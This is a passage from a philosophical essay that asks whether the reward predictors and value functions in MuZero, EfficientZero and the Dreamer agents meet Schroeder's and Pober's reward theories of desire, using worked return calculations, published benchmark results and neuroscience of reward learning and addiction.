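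MuZero's policy training compares actions with each other, although the policy network just learns to copy visit counts and never explicitly compares what the agent got with what it expected. An action becomes more probable by doing better than its alternatives. If the predictor added 1 to both moves in the example, the totals would be 3.8 and 4.6, the visits would be the same as before, and the policy would learn nothing from the extra points. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) cites a result by Grill and colleagues that MuZero's policy update approximates trust region policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. So the copying is a form of reinforcement, even though no single number in it corresponds to a burst of dopamine.

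A more serious difficulty is that the theory is about representing something as true. Juan's brain registers a reward when he sees his partner smile. But MuZero's search assigns a predicted reward to a step that the agent has not taken and may never take, and this prediction changes the policy. If the agent does take the step, training uses the reward signal for that step in the value target and uses the predicted reward only to measure the predictor's error.

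Similarly, someone might work out from a map that the left-hand road leads to a café, and get into the habit of taking it. Working this out changed the habit, but it did not make coffee rewarding. The hypothetical steps in the search don't fall under Schroeder's definition, even though it covers thinking that P as well as perceiving that P. To think that P is to take P to be true, and the search doesn't involve taking anything to be true about where the agent has gone.

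MuZero's predictor therefore only partly meets the learning requirement. It changes dispositions to act in the direction that a reward would, which is far more than the pure forecaster does, but it does not do so in response to anything represented as having happened. Received reward can also correct its influence. If the agent goes left because of a predicted reward of 2 and gets 1 point, training lowers the prediction towards 1, later searches favour right again, and the policy shifts the same way. This correction is a reason to doubt that the predictor has the authority the theory gives to received reward.

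### What planning contributed in 2020

MuZero uses its search both to choose moves and to produce training targets, and only the second use is learning. Hamrick and colleagues separated the two by building weaker versions of the program and testing them on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three tasks with simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialised policy got 0% and the full program got 100%.

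| Version | Search behind the policy targets | How it acts in training | How it acts when tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step deep | Policy alone | Policy alone | 46.7% |
| Data | One step deep | Full search | Policy alone | 66.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy alone | Policy alone | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy alone | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

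The Learn+Data version gives the most informative result for the reward theory. When Hamrick and colleagues tested it, it did not search and so added up no predicted rewards, yet it kept about nine tenths of the full program's score. Whatever the searches contributed during training had become part of the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found something similar in Atari, where the trained program still played well when it chose moves from its policy alone. They suggested that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. One would expect the policy to keep working without search if search contributes to learning as well as to the choice of moves.

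Searching at test time added little in most tasks but was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up and balance a double pendulum. The Data version performed best in the toy Pacman game and Hero. Deep searches were often unnecessary for learning, and targets from a search only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

All of these versions keep the reward predictor. Even One-Step adds the predicted reward of one step to the value of the next state. The 2020 scores therefore measure the contribution of deeper and more frequent search, not how much MuZero's skill depended on predicted reward. A direct test would set every predicted reward in the search to zero and leave the rest of the program unchanged. The pellet example suggests that MuZero would then play poorly in games with frequent points.

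### Board games, where the reward predictor is idle

MuZero does not use a reward predictor in Go, chess or shogi. Players are rewarded only at the end of the game, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward term out of the loss for these games, and *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Borges and Oliveira, 2021) also gives that term as zero for two-player zero-sum games. The dynamics function is therefore not trained to predict reward. The search has no rewards to add along a path, so with a discount factor of 1, the path's total is its leaf value.

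The search then evaluates positions with the value function alone. The value function's training target is the final result of the game, without any search value mixed in. AlphaZero's search stopped at positions that ended the game and used the true result, but MuZero's search can continue past them and scores them with the value function like any other position.

So the same algorithm pursues points in Atari with a reward predictor and wins in Go without one. If MuZero's desires were located in the reward predictor, the Atari player would have desires and the Go player would have none, although the Go player acts just as purposefully. The theory allows this result, since it does not define desire by purposeful behaviour, but whether the program has a working predictor depends on how often a game awards points, which seems the wrong kind of fact to determine whether a player wants anything.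 The alternative is to look for desire in the value function as well, but this is difficult on the original reward theory because a value function only estimates future reward.

The value function is also a poor guide by itself. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, ignores the policy, and picks the action with the highest total. Scores collapsed, even when the game's true simulator supplied the outcome of each move. They suggest this is probably because the value function makes large errors in evaluating situations that follow from actions the policy rarely takes. In the normal search, the policy keeps the program away from most of those situations. What MuZero pursues therefore depends on all its trained parts together, which makes it harder to identify any one of them as the desire.

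### Predicting sums of reward, and learning from them

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) noticed that MuZero's search uses predicted rewards only as part of a sum. For EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that needs much less experience, they therefore trained a network to output the sum directly. This sum, which they call the value prefix, is the discounted total of rewards from the root up to a given step.

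Their example comes from Pong, where a player loses a point by letting the ball past the paddle. A single screen may show that the ball will get past but not exactly when. If a predictor of single rewards outputs −1 for step 3 and 0 for step 4, and the ball gets past at step 4, both predictions are wrong. A predictor of the running sum that has reached −1 by step 4 (ignoring the discount) is right at that step whether the ball gets past at step 3 or step 4. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on the same set of Pong games. The single-reward predictor had the smaller error on the training games, but the value prefix had a much smaller error on held-out games when the model ran five steps ahead.

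With all its improvements, EfficientZero averaged 194% of a human tester's score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play, with a median of 109%. Without the value prefix, the mean fell to 148% and the median to 55%. The value prefix seemed to help mostly early in training.

The change affects what the program could be said to constitute as a reward under the reward theory. Subtracting one running sum from the next gives a figure for a single step, but the program's search can work well even if those figures are inaccurate. If the network's output constitutes anything as a punishment, it is losing a point within the next few steps, rather than the ball passing the paddle at a particular moment. This is compatible with the theory, since people's desires can be just as vague about timing.

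Researchers also differ on whether to learn from predicted rewards when real ones are available. Borges and Oliveira wanted MuZero to train on some of the paths it simulates during a search. The dynamics function predicts a reward for every step of such a path, but they ran the actions in the game itself and recorded the points instead of using the predictions as training targets. They acknowledge that this works only if the environment can return to an earlier state. Their choice suggests that they regarded predicted rewards as a substitute for real ones.

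*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that trains its reward predictor on observed rewards but builds some of its value targets without them. The rewards in older stored games came from a policy that the agent no longer follows, so for these games the program searches again from the stored situation with its current networks. The value target is then the average, over all the simulations, of the predicted rewards along the path plus the discounted leaf value. MuZero's target would instead start with real rewards from the stored game.

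Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of this target, and the bound rises with errors in the reward predictor. The program therefore uses real rewards early in training, when the predictor is poor, and for recent games, whose rewards still roughly match what the current policy would get. In their tests, this mixed scheme did better than one that always started from real rewards, and the full program beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks.

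For older games, predicted reward therefore enters both the policy target and the value target, and real points affect these targets only by training the networks. Predicted reward has a larger role in learning here than in MuZero, but it still applies to hypothetical steps, because the search simulates what the current policy would do. The program also stops using predicted rewards in its value targets where Wang and colleagues expect them to be less accurate than the recorded points, so their use still depends on how well they forecast the reward signal.

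## Dreamer: behaviour learned from predicted reward

Dreamer's world model produces many short imagined trajectories, its reward predictor scores each step, and the program adjusts its policy according to the scores. To act in the environment, Dreamer samples an action from the policy without searching first. Predicted reward therefore influences its behaviour only through learning, which is the subject of the reward theory of desire.

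### PlaNet: predicted reward that only guides choices

Dreamer developed from PlaNet, an agent that uses predicted reward only to choose actions. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) trained PlaNet to control simulated bodies from camera images, for example to make a cheetah run or catch a ball in a cup. PlaNet has a world model with a reward predictor, but no policy network or value function. To choose an action, it draws many random sequences of future actions, runs each one through the world model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then draws new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats this process several times. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, receives the next image, and starts again from random sequences.

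Suppose PlaNet leans the cheetah forward because it predicts high rewards for doing so. The predictions explain the action, but they do not make PlaNet more disposed to lean forward the next time it is in the same position. Its dispositions change only when training on real images and real reward signals changes its world model. PlaNet therefore fails the learning requirement, even though it uses predicted reward to choose every action.

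### The recurrent world model

PlaNet introduced the recurrent state-space model, the kind of world model that Dreamer used through its third version. Its latent state has two parts. One is a running memory, h, which the program updates at each step from the previous latent state and action. The other, z, is a random sample that fills in what the memory leaves open about the present moment. With ~ for "sampled from", x for the camera image and a for the action:

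hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(hₜ, xₜ) on a real step

zₜ ~ p(hₜ) on an imagined step

On a real step, an encoder network computes z from the memory and the image. An imagined step has no image, so another network predicts z from the memory alone. Training brings these predictions closer to the encoder's output, and the rest of the program can take either as input. Hafner and colleagues found that PlaNet needed both parts of the latent state. It is hard to carry information across many steps in a purely random state. A memory without randomness cannot represent several possible futures, which makes it easy for a planner to exploit the model's mistakes.

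The reward predictor takes the latent state (h, z) and outputs a predicted reward. A continue predictor takes the same input and estimates whether the episode will go on, since the agent collects no more reward once it ends, for example when a player dies. In DreamerV3, the third version, both predictors are very small networks, so most of the processing needed to describe the situation happens earlier, when the model computes the latent state.

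*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DreamerV3, describes a reward predictor that spreads probability over a fixed range of possible rewards and outputs their weighted average. Unlike MuZero's method, this does not distort averages.

Dreamer's latent states are also better candidates for representations than MuZero's. During training, a decoder network reconstructs the camera image from the latent state, so the state must carry information about the scene, whether or not that information helps to predict reward. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues tested the effect of preventing either the reward and value prediction errors or the image reconstruction errors from shaping the latent states. DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the image reconstruction errors. This resembles the arrangement Schroeder describes in animals,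 where the reward system receives the output of an independent capacity to perceive or think that P.

Several later variants, including *MuDreamer* (2024), drop the decoder and learn the world model without redrawing images. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) train the world model to predict the encoder's output for the next image instead. Their agent matched DreamerV3 on tasks with simulated bodies and did much better on four tasks that required memory and navigation. It kept the reward and continue predictors and learned its behaviour the same way as DreamerV3.

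### Learning from imagined trajectories

Dreamer trains two further networks, an actor (its policy) and a critic (its value function), on imagined trajectories. Each trajectory starts from the latent state of a real step in the agent's stored experience. The actor samples an action, the world model produces the next latent state, the reward predictor predicts its reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trains on each real step about 32 times. If it starts a 15-step trajectory from that step each time, it trains the actor and critic on roughly 480 imagined steps for every real one.

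The program then works backwards along the trajectory and computes a λ-return for each step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, V is the critic's output and s is the latent state. (The formula uses the value of the next state, following the second version of Dreamer, as do Bredis and colleagues. The DreamerV3 paper prints the value of the current state instead.) The bracket combines two estimates of what comes after the present step, the critic's value for the next state and the return the program has already computed from later predicted rewards. With λ = 0, only the critic's estimate counts. With λ = 1, the program adds up predicted rewards to the end of the trajectory and uses the critic's value for everything beyond. Dreamer sets λ at 0.95, so predicted rewards count heavily.

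The critic learns to output the λ-return. The actor learns from the advantage:

Aₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ)

Training makes a sampled action more probable in that state if its advantage is positive, and less probable if its advantage is negative. DreamerV3 scales down large advantages without changing their sign, and adds a small bonus for varied behaviour.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, V(s₀) = V(s₁) = 1, R₂ = V(s₂) = 2 and r₀ = 0. The actor has taken some action in s₀, and the reward predictor outputs r₁ = 1 for the following step. Then

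R₁ = 1 + 0.9(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.8

R₀ = 0 + 0.9(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.8) = 1.71

and the advantage of the action is 1.71 − 1 = +0.71, so training strengthens it. If the predictor had output −1 instead, R₁ would be 0.8 and R₀ would be 0.81. The advantage would be −0.19, and training would weaken the action. The imagined states, the actions and the critic's values are the same in both cases, so the reward predictor alone decides whether the disposition gets stronger or weaker. The environment plays no part in the calculation, because nothing has happened in it.

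With λ = 0, the advantage equals r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀), which is the temporal-difference error δ with a predicted reward in place of a real one. With a larger λ, it is a sum of such errors along the trajectory, with later ones counting for less. In the example, γλ is 0.45 and the errors are −0.1 at the first step and 1.8 at the next, so the advantage is −0.1 + 0.45 × 1.8 = 0.71.

The critic's estimate of the present state's value, V(s₀), lowers the advantage. As training raises this estimate towards 1.71, the advantage shrinks towards 0, just as the rat stopped learning from the cheese once the sound had led it to expect cheese.

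The continue predictor can also reverse the result. If it predicts that the episode will end at s₁, the reward of 1 still counts but nothing after it does. R₁ is then 1, R₀ is 0.9, and the advantage is −0.1. Training makes the action less likely, even though the only non-zero reward on the path is positive. So Dreamer can learn to avoid dying without any predicted punishment for it, because death cuts off rewards that the critic's estimate included.

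### How the learning signal changed between versions

The first version of Dreamer, described in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), used the same returns but trained its actor by calculating how a small change in an action would change the return. This calculation is possible because the world model, reward predictor and critic are all neural networks. If steering slightly further left would raise the return, training shifts the policy slightly left. Across 20 control tasks, this agent averaged 823 points against PlaNet's 332. The learned policy accounts for only part of the gain, because Dreamer's critic also takes into account rewards beyond the end of the imagined trajectory, which PlaNet ignores.

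The first Dreamer learns from a slope rather than a difference between received and expected reward, so it fits the reward theory's account of the learning signal less well than its successors do. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which used advantages for Atari games and slopes for simulated bodies because each had worked better in that domain. DreamerV3 uses advantages for both.

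In the first two versions, real rewards trained the reward predictor but did not directly train the actor or the critic. In DreamerV3, the critic trains on both imagined trajectories, with a weight of 1, and stored trajectories with the rewards the environment delivered, with a weight of 0.3. Hafner and colleagues write that the actor and critic learn purely from imagined trajectories before they describe this exception, which they added for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

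Suppose the imagined trajectories from some state give a return of 1.71, while the stored ones give 0.81 because the predictor has the sign of one reward wrong. If the critic simply averaged these returns using the two weights, its estimate would be near 1.50. Lowering the estimate raises the advantage of every action in that state equally, so on average it favours none of them. But the estimate also enters the returns of earlier actions that lead to that state, so the actor becomes less inclined to move towards a state whose rewards the predictor overestimates. In DreamerV3, real reward can therefore influence behaviour without passing through the reward predictor, although every individual reward in the actor's own calculations is still predicted.

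*Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, published in Nature in 2025, describes DreamerV3. The result that attracted the most attention was in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a large, randomly generated world. Getting a diamond requires a long series of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. The researchers gave the agent a reward of 1 the first time it got each of 12 items on the way to a diamond in an episode, with small rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without human examples. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that it needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one. Every agent they trained found a diamond at some point, but at the end of training the agents did so in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that the recurrent model's poor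 long-term memory may explain this low rate.

### Minecraft without playing Minecraft

DreamerV3 alternates between practising in imagination and playing the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which kept the imagined practice but replaced play with a fixed set of recordings. The agent did not act in Minecraft until it was tested.

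The recordings contained 2,541 hours of video of hired players in Minecraft, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. They had no reward signal, so the researchers added one afterwards. They defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and used the events logged in the recordings to mark where a player had completed one. The rewards were binary and sparse.

The world model is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, rather than a recurrent state-space model. Training had three phases. In the first, the world model learned to predict video. In the second, the program learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict the rewards for whichever task it received as input. In the third, it practised in imagination. Only the policy and the value function changed in this phase, and both learned from predicted rewards. A copy of the imitating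 policy stayed fixed to keep the new policy from straying too far from human play.

Dreamer 4 also differs from DreamerV3 in using only the sign of each advantage, not its size. It makes imagined actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In the worked example, a predicted reward of 1 would give a positive advantage and a predicted reward of −1 a negative one, and Dreamer 4 would use only those signs.

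The researchers then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each, and compared it with the policy from before the third phase.

| Item obtained | Imitation only | After practice in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

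The iron pickaxe result is the best evidence. The number of episodes in which the agent obtained one rose from 169 to 290, which is far too large an increase to be explained by chance variation between episodes. Successful episodes also reached the pickaxe sooner, in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. The paper's headline result, the diamond, comes from about seven episodes. The agent learned most of its skill at the early steps by imitation, and during the test the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of tasks, so it did not have to discover that it needed wood before stone.

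Still, the comparison isolates the third phase, in which no reward signal arrived. The policy improved at a game it had never played because its practice made high predicted rewards more frequent. Real rewards, recorded as labels on other players' games, affected the policy only through the earlier training of the reward predictor. The improvement carried over to the real game, so the predictions must have been accurate enough to be useful. A predictor that rewarded the wrong things would have changed the policy just as readily, with worse results.

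### The case that Dreamer's predictor constitutes reward

The Dreamer papers are about engineering and do not discuss desire, so this section applies Schroeder's definition to the algorithm. The reward predictor takes Dreamer's latent state, which represents a situation, and outputs a number. That number contributes positively to the advantage, which strengthens or weakens dispositions to act. The actor's calculations use no other reward. The predictor therefore seems to constitute certain situations, such as having an iron pickaxe, as rewards for Dreamer.

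Dreamer makes two kinds of prediction, and only one has the role of Khan's forecast about the death penalty. The program subtracts the critic's estimate of the present state, as Khan's brain subtracted her forecast. The predicted reward has the role of the reward that her brain registered at the news. Training fits both predictions to something, but raising the critic's estimate lowers the advantage, while raising the predicted reward increases it. If an internal state's role in learning is what matters, being a prediction does not rule out the predicted reward as a reward.

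The development of DreamerV3 shows how directly the reward predictor can drive learning. Hafner and colleagues noticed that if the reward predictor and the critic started with random weights, they could produce large predicted rewards before the agent had learned anything, which delayed learning. They then set the output weights to zero at the start so that the agent would not "hallucinate rewards and values". The random predictions had affected learning, despite being meaningless, because the agent learned from them as reward. The word "hallucinate", though, implies that the predictions could be right or wrong.

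Dreamer raises the same difficulty as MuZero's hypothetical steps, since an imagined trajectory has not happened. But MuZero's search resembles working out a route on a map, whereas Dreamer's practice is more like a dream, and people usually take the events of a dream to be happening. If Juan dreamed that his partner smiled, and his brain responded with a positive learning signal, the theory would give little reason to deny that the signal came from his desire for her to smile. Similarly, Dreamer's actor and reward predictor take the same kind of input whether a latent state is imagined or real, and nothing in either network distinguishes the two.

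The comparison is imperfect because the program as a whole keeps imagination apart from experience. It never trains its world model on imagined images or sends imagined actions to the game. One could say that it only supposes that the imagined steps happen, but the parts of Dreamer that learn behaviour cannot distinguish supposing from believing. It is therefore less clear than it was for MuZero that the hypothetical steps fall outside the definition.

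Dreamer uses predicted rewards only in training, while agents that search, such as PlaNet and MuZero, use them when deciding what to do.

| Agent | Predicted reward when choosing a real action | Predicted reward in training the policy | Real reward directly in training the value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Yes | No policy network | No value function |
| MuZero (Atari) | Yes | Yes, through visit counts | Yes |
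| Dreamer, DreamerV2 | No | Yes, through the return | No |
| DreamerV3 | No | Yes, through the return | Yes, at a lower weight |
| Dreamer 4 | No | Yes, through the sign of the advantage | No |

A fully trained Dreamer would play exactly as before if its reward predictor were deleted. On an action-based account of desire, this would suggest that the desire was never in the predictor. The reward theory identifies a desire with a standing capacity to contribute to learning, so on that theory deleting the predictor would remove the desire, if there was one, and leave the habits it had produced. People sometimes seem to be in this condition, for example when they keep up a routine after they have stopped caring about its purpose. PlaNet, by contrast, needs its predictor to choose sensibly, but even with it has nothing that the reward theory would count as a desire.

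### The relay objection

The main objection to this argument is that the predictor contributes to learning only by passing on a reward that something else has set. The researchers decided that diamonds would earn a reward of 1. If they had rewarded collecting dirt, training would have produced a predictor that gave high scores to dirt.

If the objection is just that the predictor's outputs have an outside cause, it would also rule out human rewards. Sugar is presumably rewarding to people because of how their ancestors evolved, and a different history might have made something else rewarding, but the reward theory still locates the reward in how the brain is organised now. It also can't matter that the predictor is an intermediate link. In a brain, the representation of a smile affects the learning signal through many neurons, each passing on activity from others, and the theory can treat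 the whole arrangement as the desire.

When Dreamer imagines crafting a pickaxe, there is no reward signal for the predictor to pass on, so it has to estimate the reward for a step that the environment has never scored. The predictor is like a skating coach who has learned the judges' tastes and marks every practice run. The skater changes her routine in response to the coach's marks, although the judges never see most of her runs.

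The real difficulty is that the predictor, like the coach, still has to match an outside standard. If the coach gives a jump 5.8 and the judges give it 4.9, he was wrong, and a good coach will mark the next one lower. The first three versions of Dreamer correct the predictor in the same way for as long as they keep learning in the environment. This counts against both the predictor's authority and its independence, since it is trained to keep predicted reward in line with the reward signal. On this version of the objection, having to match that signal disqualifies the predictor.

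This is a stronger objection, but accepting it has an odd consequence. If the predictor does not constitute a reward for Dreamer, we would expect the reward signal to do so, since it is the standard the predictor has to match. But in the first two versions, the reward signal never contributes to the advantage. It trains the world model through a forecasting error, which is the wrong kind of error for the theory. The reward signal therefore has the authority the theory requires, but only the predicted reward has the right effect on learning. In an animal, according to the theory, one state has both. DreamerV3 reduces this separation slightly by training its critic on some real rewards.

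Someone who accepts the theory could conclude from the relay objection that Dreamer has no desires, rather than that its desires are somewhere else. Alternatively, they could follow de Font Reaulx and relax the demand for authority. Having to match an outside standard would then be normal for rewards and could not disqualify the predictor, but the theory would lose the sharp distinction it depends on.

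A third response treats the predictor like the forecaster whose output an engineer connected to a player's learning. If the predictor outputs 1 for a step that would really bring −1, it is wrong about the reward signal, but 1 is still the reward the actor learns from. On this view, authority is relative to a learner, and the predictor has authority for the actor during each round of practice. This seems to be the best available answer to the authority requirement, but it doesn't show that the predictor is independent, because the next correction can override whatever the predictor treated as rewarding.

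Dreamer 4 is a harder case for the objection. Once its third training phase begins, the reward predictor receives no more labels, so nothing corrects its errors. Its predictions can still differ from the real rewards, but they determine everything the policy learns from then on. The predictor looks independent because it continues to drive learning without being paired with real reward again.

However, a test of independence must allow the learner to detect that the association has ended. Dreamer 4 cannot detect this in its third phase, but a DreamerV3 agent can, because it continues to collect real rewards and retrain its predictor on them.

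## Desire as expected reward

Arpaly and Schroeder locate desire where the reward system registers reward. Pober accepts their account of the system but locates desire in the part that expects reward. On his revised reward theory, to desire P is for one's reward system to expect that P will be rewarding. A reward predictor seems to fit this theory, since it only outputs an expected reward. But a value function also predicts reward, over a longer period, and may fit the theory better.

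### Marge and Homer

Pober introduces the theory with two imaginary people. Marge has never tasted frog legs, and the thought of eating them disgusts her. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

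Suppose Marge's reward system expected 0 from frog legs and received 1, while Homer's expected 1 from a Milky Way and received 0. On the original theory, as Pober reads it, Marge wanted frog legs all along, and Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. On the revised theory, Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them, and Homer wanted the Milky Way until he bit into it.

The original theory implies that Homer did not want the chocolate, since it brought him no reward. Pober instead derives the theory's implications from the sign of the learning signal, which was positive for Marge and negative for Homer, but this is not quite right. If the chocolate had brought Homer a reward of 0.4, the signal would still have been negative, at −0.6, yet the theory would imply that he wanted the chocolate to some degree, because it contributed positively to the signal.

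A defender of the original theory can redescribe what Marge and Homer wanted. Perhaps Marge wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, and Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed that a Milky Way would provide it. Pober grants that this reply is available but thinks it leaves out the desires we would naturally say they had. He seems to be right about Homer, whose craving is a very clear example of desire. Marge's case is weaker evidence, because people sometimes say they didn't know they wanted something until they got it.

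Pober's final definition of desire includes only expectations of reward that the reward system computes. Arpaly and Schroeder already distinguish "visceral" expectations, which reflect what the reward system has computed, from "intellectual" ones. Homer's expectation showed in his watering mouth, whereas Marge's was a belief. Someone who believes a friend's assurance that a film will be rewarding does not thereby want to see it. The pure forecaster also still wants nothing on the revised theory, because it isn't part of a system that learns from reward.

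### The timing argument

Pober does not rest his case on intuitions about frog legs. His main argument concerns when the different parts of the reward system become active:

1. Desires cause people and animals to try to get things.
2. One tries to get something before one has it.
3. Before one has it, the system's expectation of reward can respond to the prospect, but its record of received reward cannot.
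4. So the desires that are at work when one acts, occurrent desires, are activity in the part that expects reward.
5. An occurrent desire is a standing desire that has become active.
6. So standing desires are also states of the part that expects reward.

Both parts are always running, but Pober uses "activity" to mean a change in response to the thing desired. As Homer unwraps the chocolate, his system registers that he is receiving no reward from it, and this reading does not change until he takes a bite.

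Experiments support the assumption that something in the reward system affects choices before any reward arrives. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, researchers electrically stimulated the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, while monkeys considered whether to choose an object. Stimulating some of the 56 sites made the monkeys more likely to choose the object, and stimulating others made them less likely to. This does not show that an expectation of reward was responsible, because neurons there carried signals about the coming choice as well as the object's value.

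The second premise has exceptions. A person may stay in a warm bath because they want to be warm, although they already are. Pober could reply that the person expects more warmth in the next moment.

A more promising objection is that a desire can cause an action indirectly. Suppose a rat presses a lever for cheese. Cheese was rewarding on earlier occasions, those rewards raised the rat's expectations, and the expectations now cause the press. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the rat's desire for cheese causes the press through the expectations it helped to produce. They would then reject the fourth step, because the immediate cause of an action need not be the desire.

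However, this reply fits Homer's case badly. It implies that if chocolate bars stopped being rewarding to him years ago, a desire he no longer has is causing him to buy one. It seems more natural to say that he wants one now.

The revised theory has difficulty explaining desires for things that nobody has experienced. On Pober's account, the reward system calculates expected reward from the values it has recorded for kinds of things it has already encountered. Khan wants the United States to abolish the death penalty, but has never seen it do so. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, writes that desire requires "a prediction, or at least a representation, of reward", and counts wishes for impossible things, such as flying to Mars, as desires. A representation could be enough for the original theory, which only requires that Khan be organised so that news of abolition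 would be rewarding. Pober's account requires Khan's reward system to predict reward from abolition, presumably by generalising from other good news.

### Does an addict want the drug that much?

The two theories disagree about addiction, and Pober uses this case to show why the choice between them matters. He and Arpaly and Schroeder agree that an addict's reward system consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug brings. Suppose it predicts 10 and receives 4. The error of −6 would ordinarily lower the prediction, but drugs interfere with the learning signal. The review *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) notes that amphetamine and cocaine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's influence on other neurons. According to one leading theory, described in a post on the Blog of the APA (2025), this interference makes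 the value of drug-taking in the brain keep increasing.

Arpaly and Schroeder think addicts intrinsically desire the drug, but that an inflated expectation of reward makes their motivation out of proportion to that desire. They think people deserve blame only for what their intrinsic desires lead them to do, so an addict is less to blame than someone whose equally strong motivation comes entirely from desire. If Pober is right, this argument fails, because the inflated expectation is itself the desire. He allows that there may be other reasons to blame addicts less.

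Ordinary language supports Pober's view. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, call the addict's abnormal motivation a desire for the drug, one that "takes on a life of its own". They add that someone who cannot control their dopamine system may still be able to control how it influences their actions. If responsibility depends on that kind of control, we cannot use the blame an addict deserves to decide which theory of desire is correct.

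Addiction adds some weight to the timing argument. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish the force that properly belongs to the desire from the extra force that expectation adds. But before the addict takes the drug, neither force can come from receiving reward. In the example, the full 10 affects the addict's behaviour as expectation, and we can identify 4 of that as proper only by comparing it with what the drug later brings. This may be a reasonable way to divide the force when assigning blame, but it does not identify two separate causes of the addict's action.

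The neuroscience is less settled than either side suggests. Pober takes the finding about inflated expectations from Berridge and Robinson, and acknowledges that he is translating it into his own terms. Berridge and Robinson think that dopamine makes cues and rewards attractive, so addicts can increasingly "want" a drug without liking it more. They do not think that the brain structures in question compute expected or received reward.

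### A light that predicts juice

Defining desire as expected reward requires an account of the standing state underlying the expectation. Under Pober's condition, the reward system must treat representations of a cue Q as the basis for a learning signal just when Q is a learned predictor of P, where P is rewarding in its own right. On this account, a monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to signs of juice. The system must also contain a real link between Q and P, because otherwise it would make no sense to call a response to Q a desire for P.

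The creature must have learned the link. In experiments on blocking, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenters then pair the light with a sound, and food reliably follows both. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food, but it doesn't learn to treat the sound as one, because the light already predicted the food. So the sound would not count as a Q for the rat, even though food always follows it.

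Pober illustrates the condition with an experiment in which monkeys got apple juice by pressing the correct one of two levers when a light came on. At first their dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired in a burst when the light came on instead. Pober cites *Neuronal activity in monkey ventral striatum related to the expectation of reward* (Schultz, Apicella and colleagues, 1992), but that paper concerns 420 neurons in the ventral striatum and a task in which coloured lights signalled whether to reach. His description is closer to *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, in which Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993) recorded dopamine neurons while two monkeys learned tasks with two levers. Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, credit the 1993 paper with the finding.

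The 1993 results are messier than Pober's summary. The share of neurons that responded to the juice fell from 25% of 76 during learning to 9% of 163 afterwards. The share that responded to the light indicating the correct lever also fell, from 56% to 44%, instead of rising as the response to the juice faded. The monkeys had already learned a simpler task with a light and a lever, so such cues were not new to them. The 1997 review by Schultz and colleagues describes a cleaner case, with one light, one lever and an untrained monkey. Early on, most of the neurons fired after the juice. After several days of training they fired at the light instead, and if no juice came, their firing dropped exactly when the juice was due.

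The learning signal at the light matters for the revised theory because, like the rat's at the sound that predicted cheese, it comes from a change in expectation and not from any reward received.

### Which part of a program expects reward?

The same task shows how a reward predictor and a value function would differ. Suppose a program waits for a light, reaches for the lever when the light comes on, and then gets juice worth 1. Both networks have finished learning, and γ = 0.9. The light comes on unpredictably after long waits, so the value of waiting is near 0.

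| Step | Predicted reward for the step | Value at the start of the step | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, then the light comes on | 0 | 0 | +0.81 |
| Light on, then hand on the lever | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hand on the lever, then juice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

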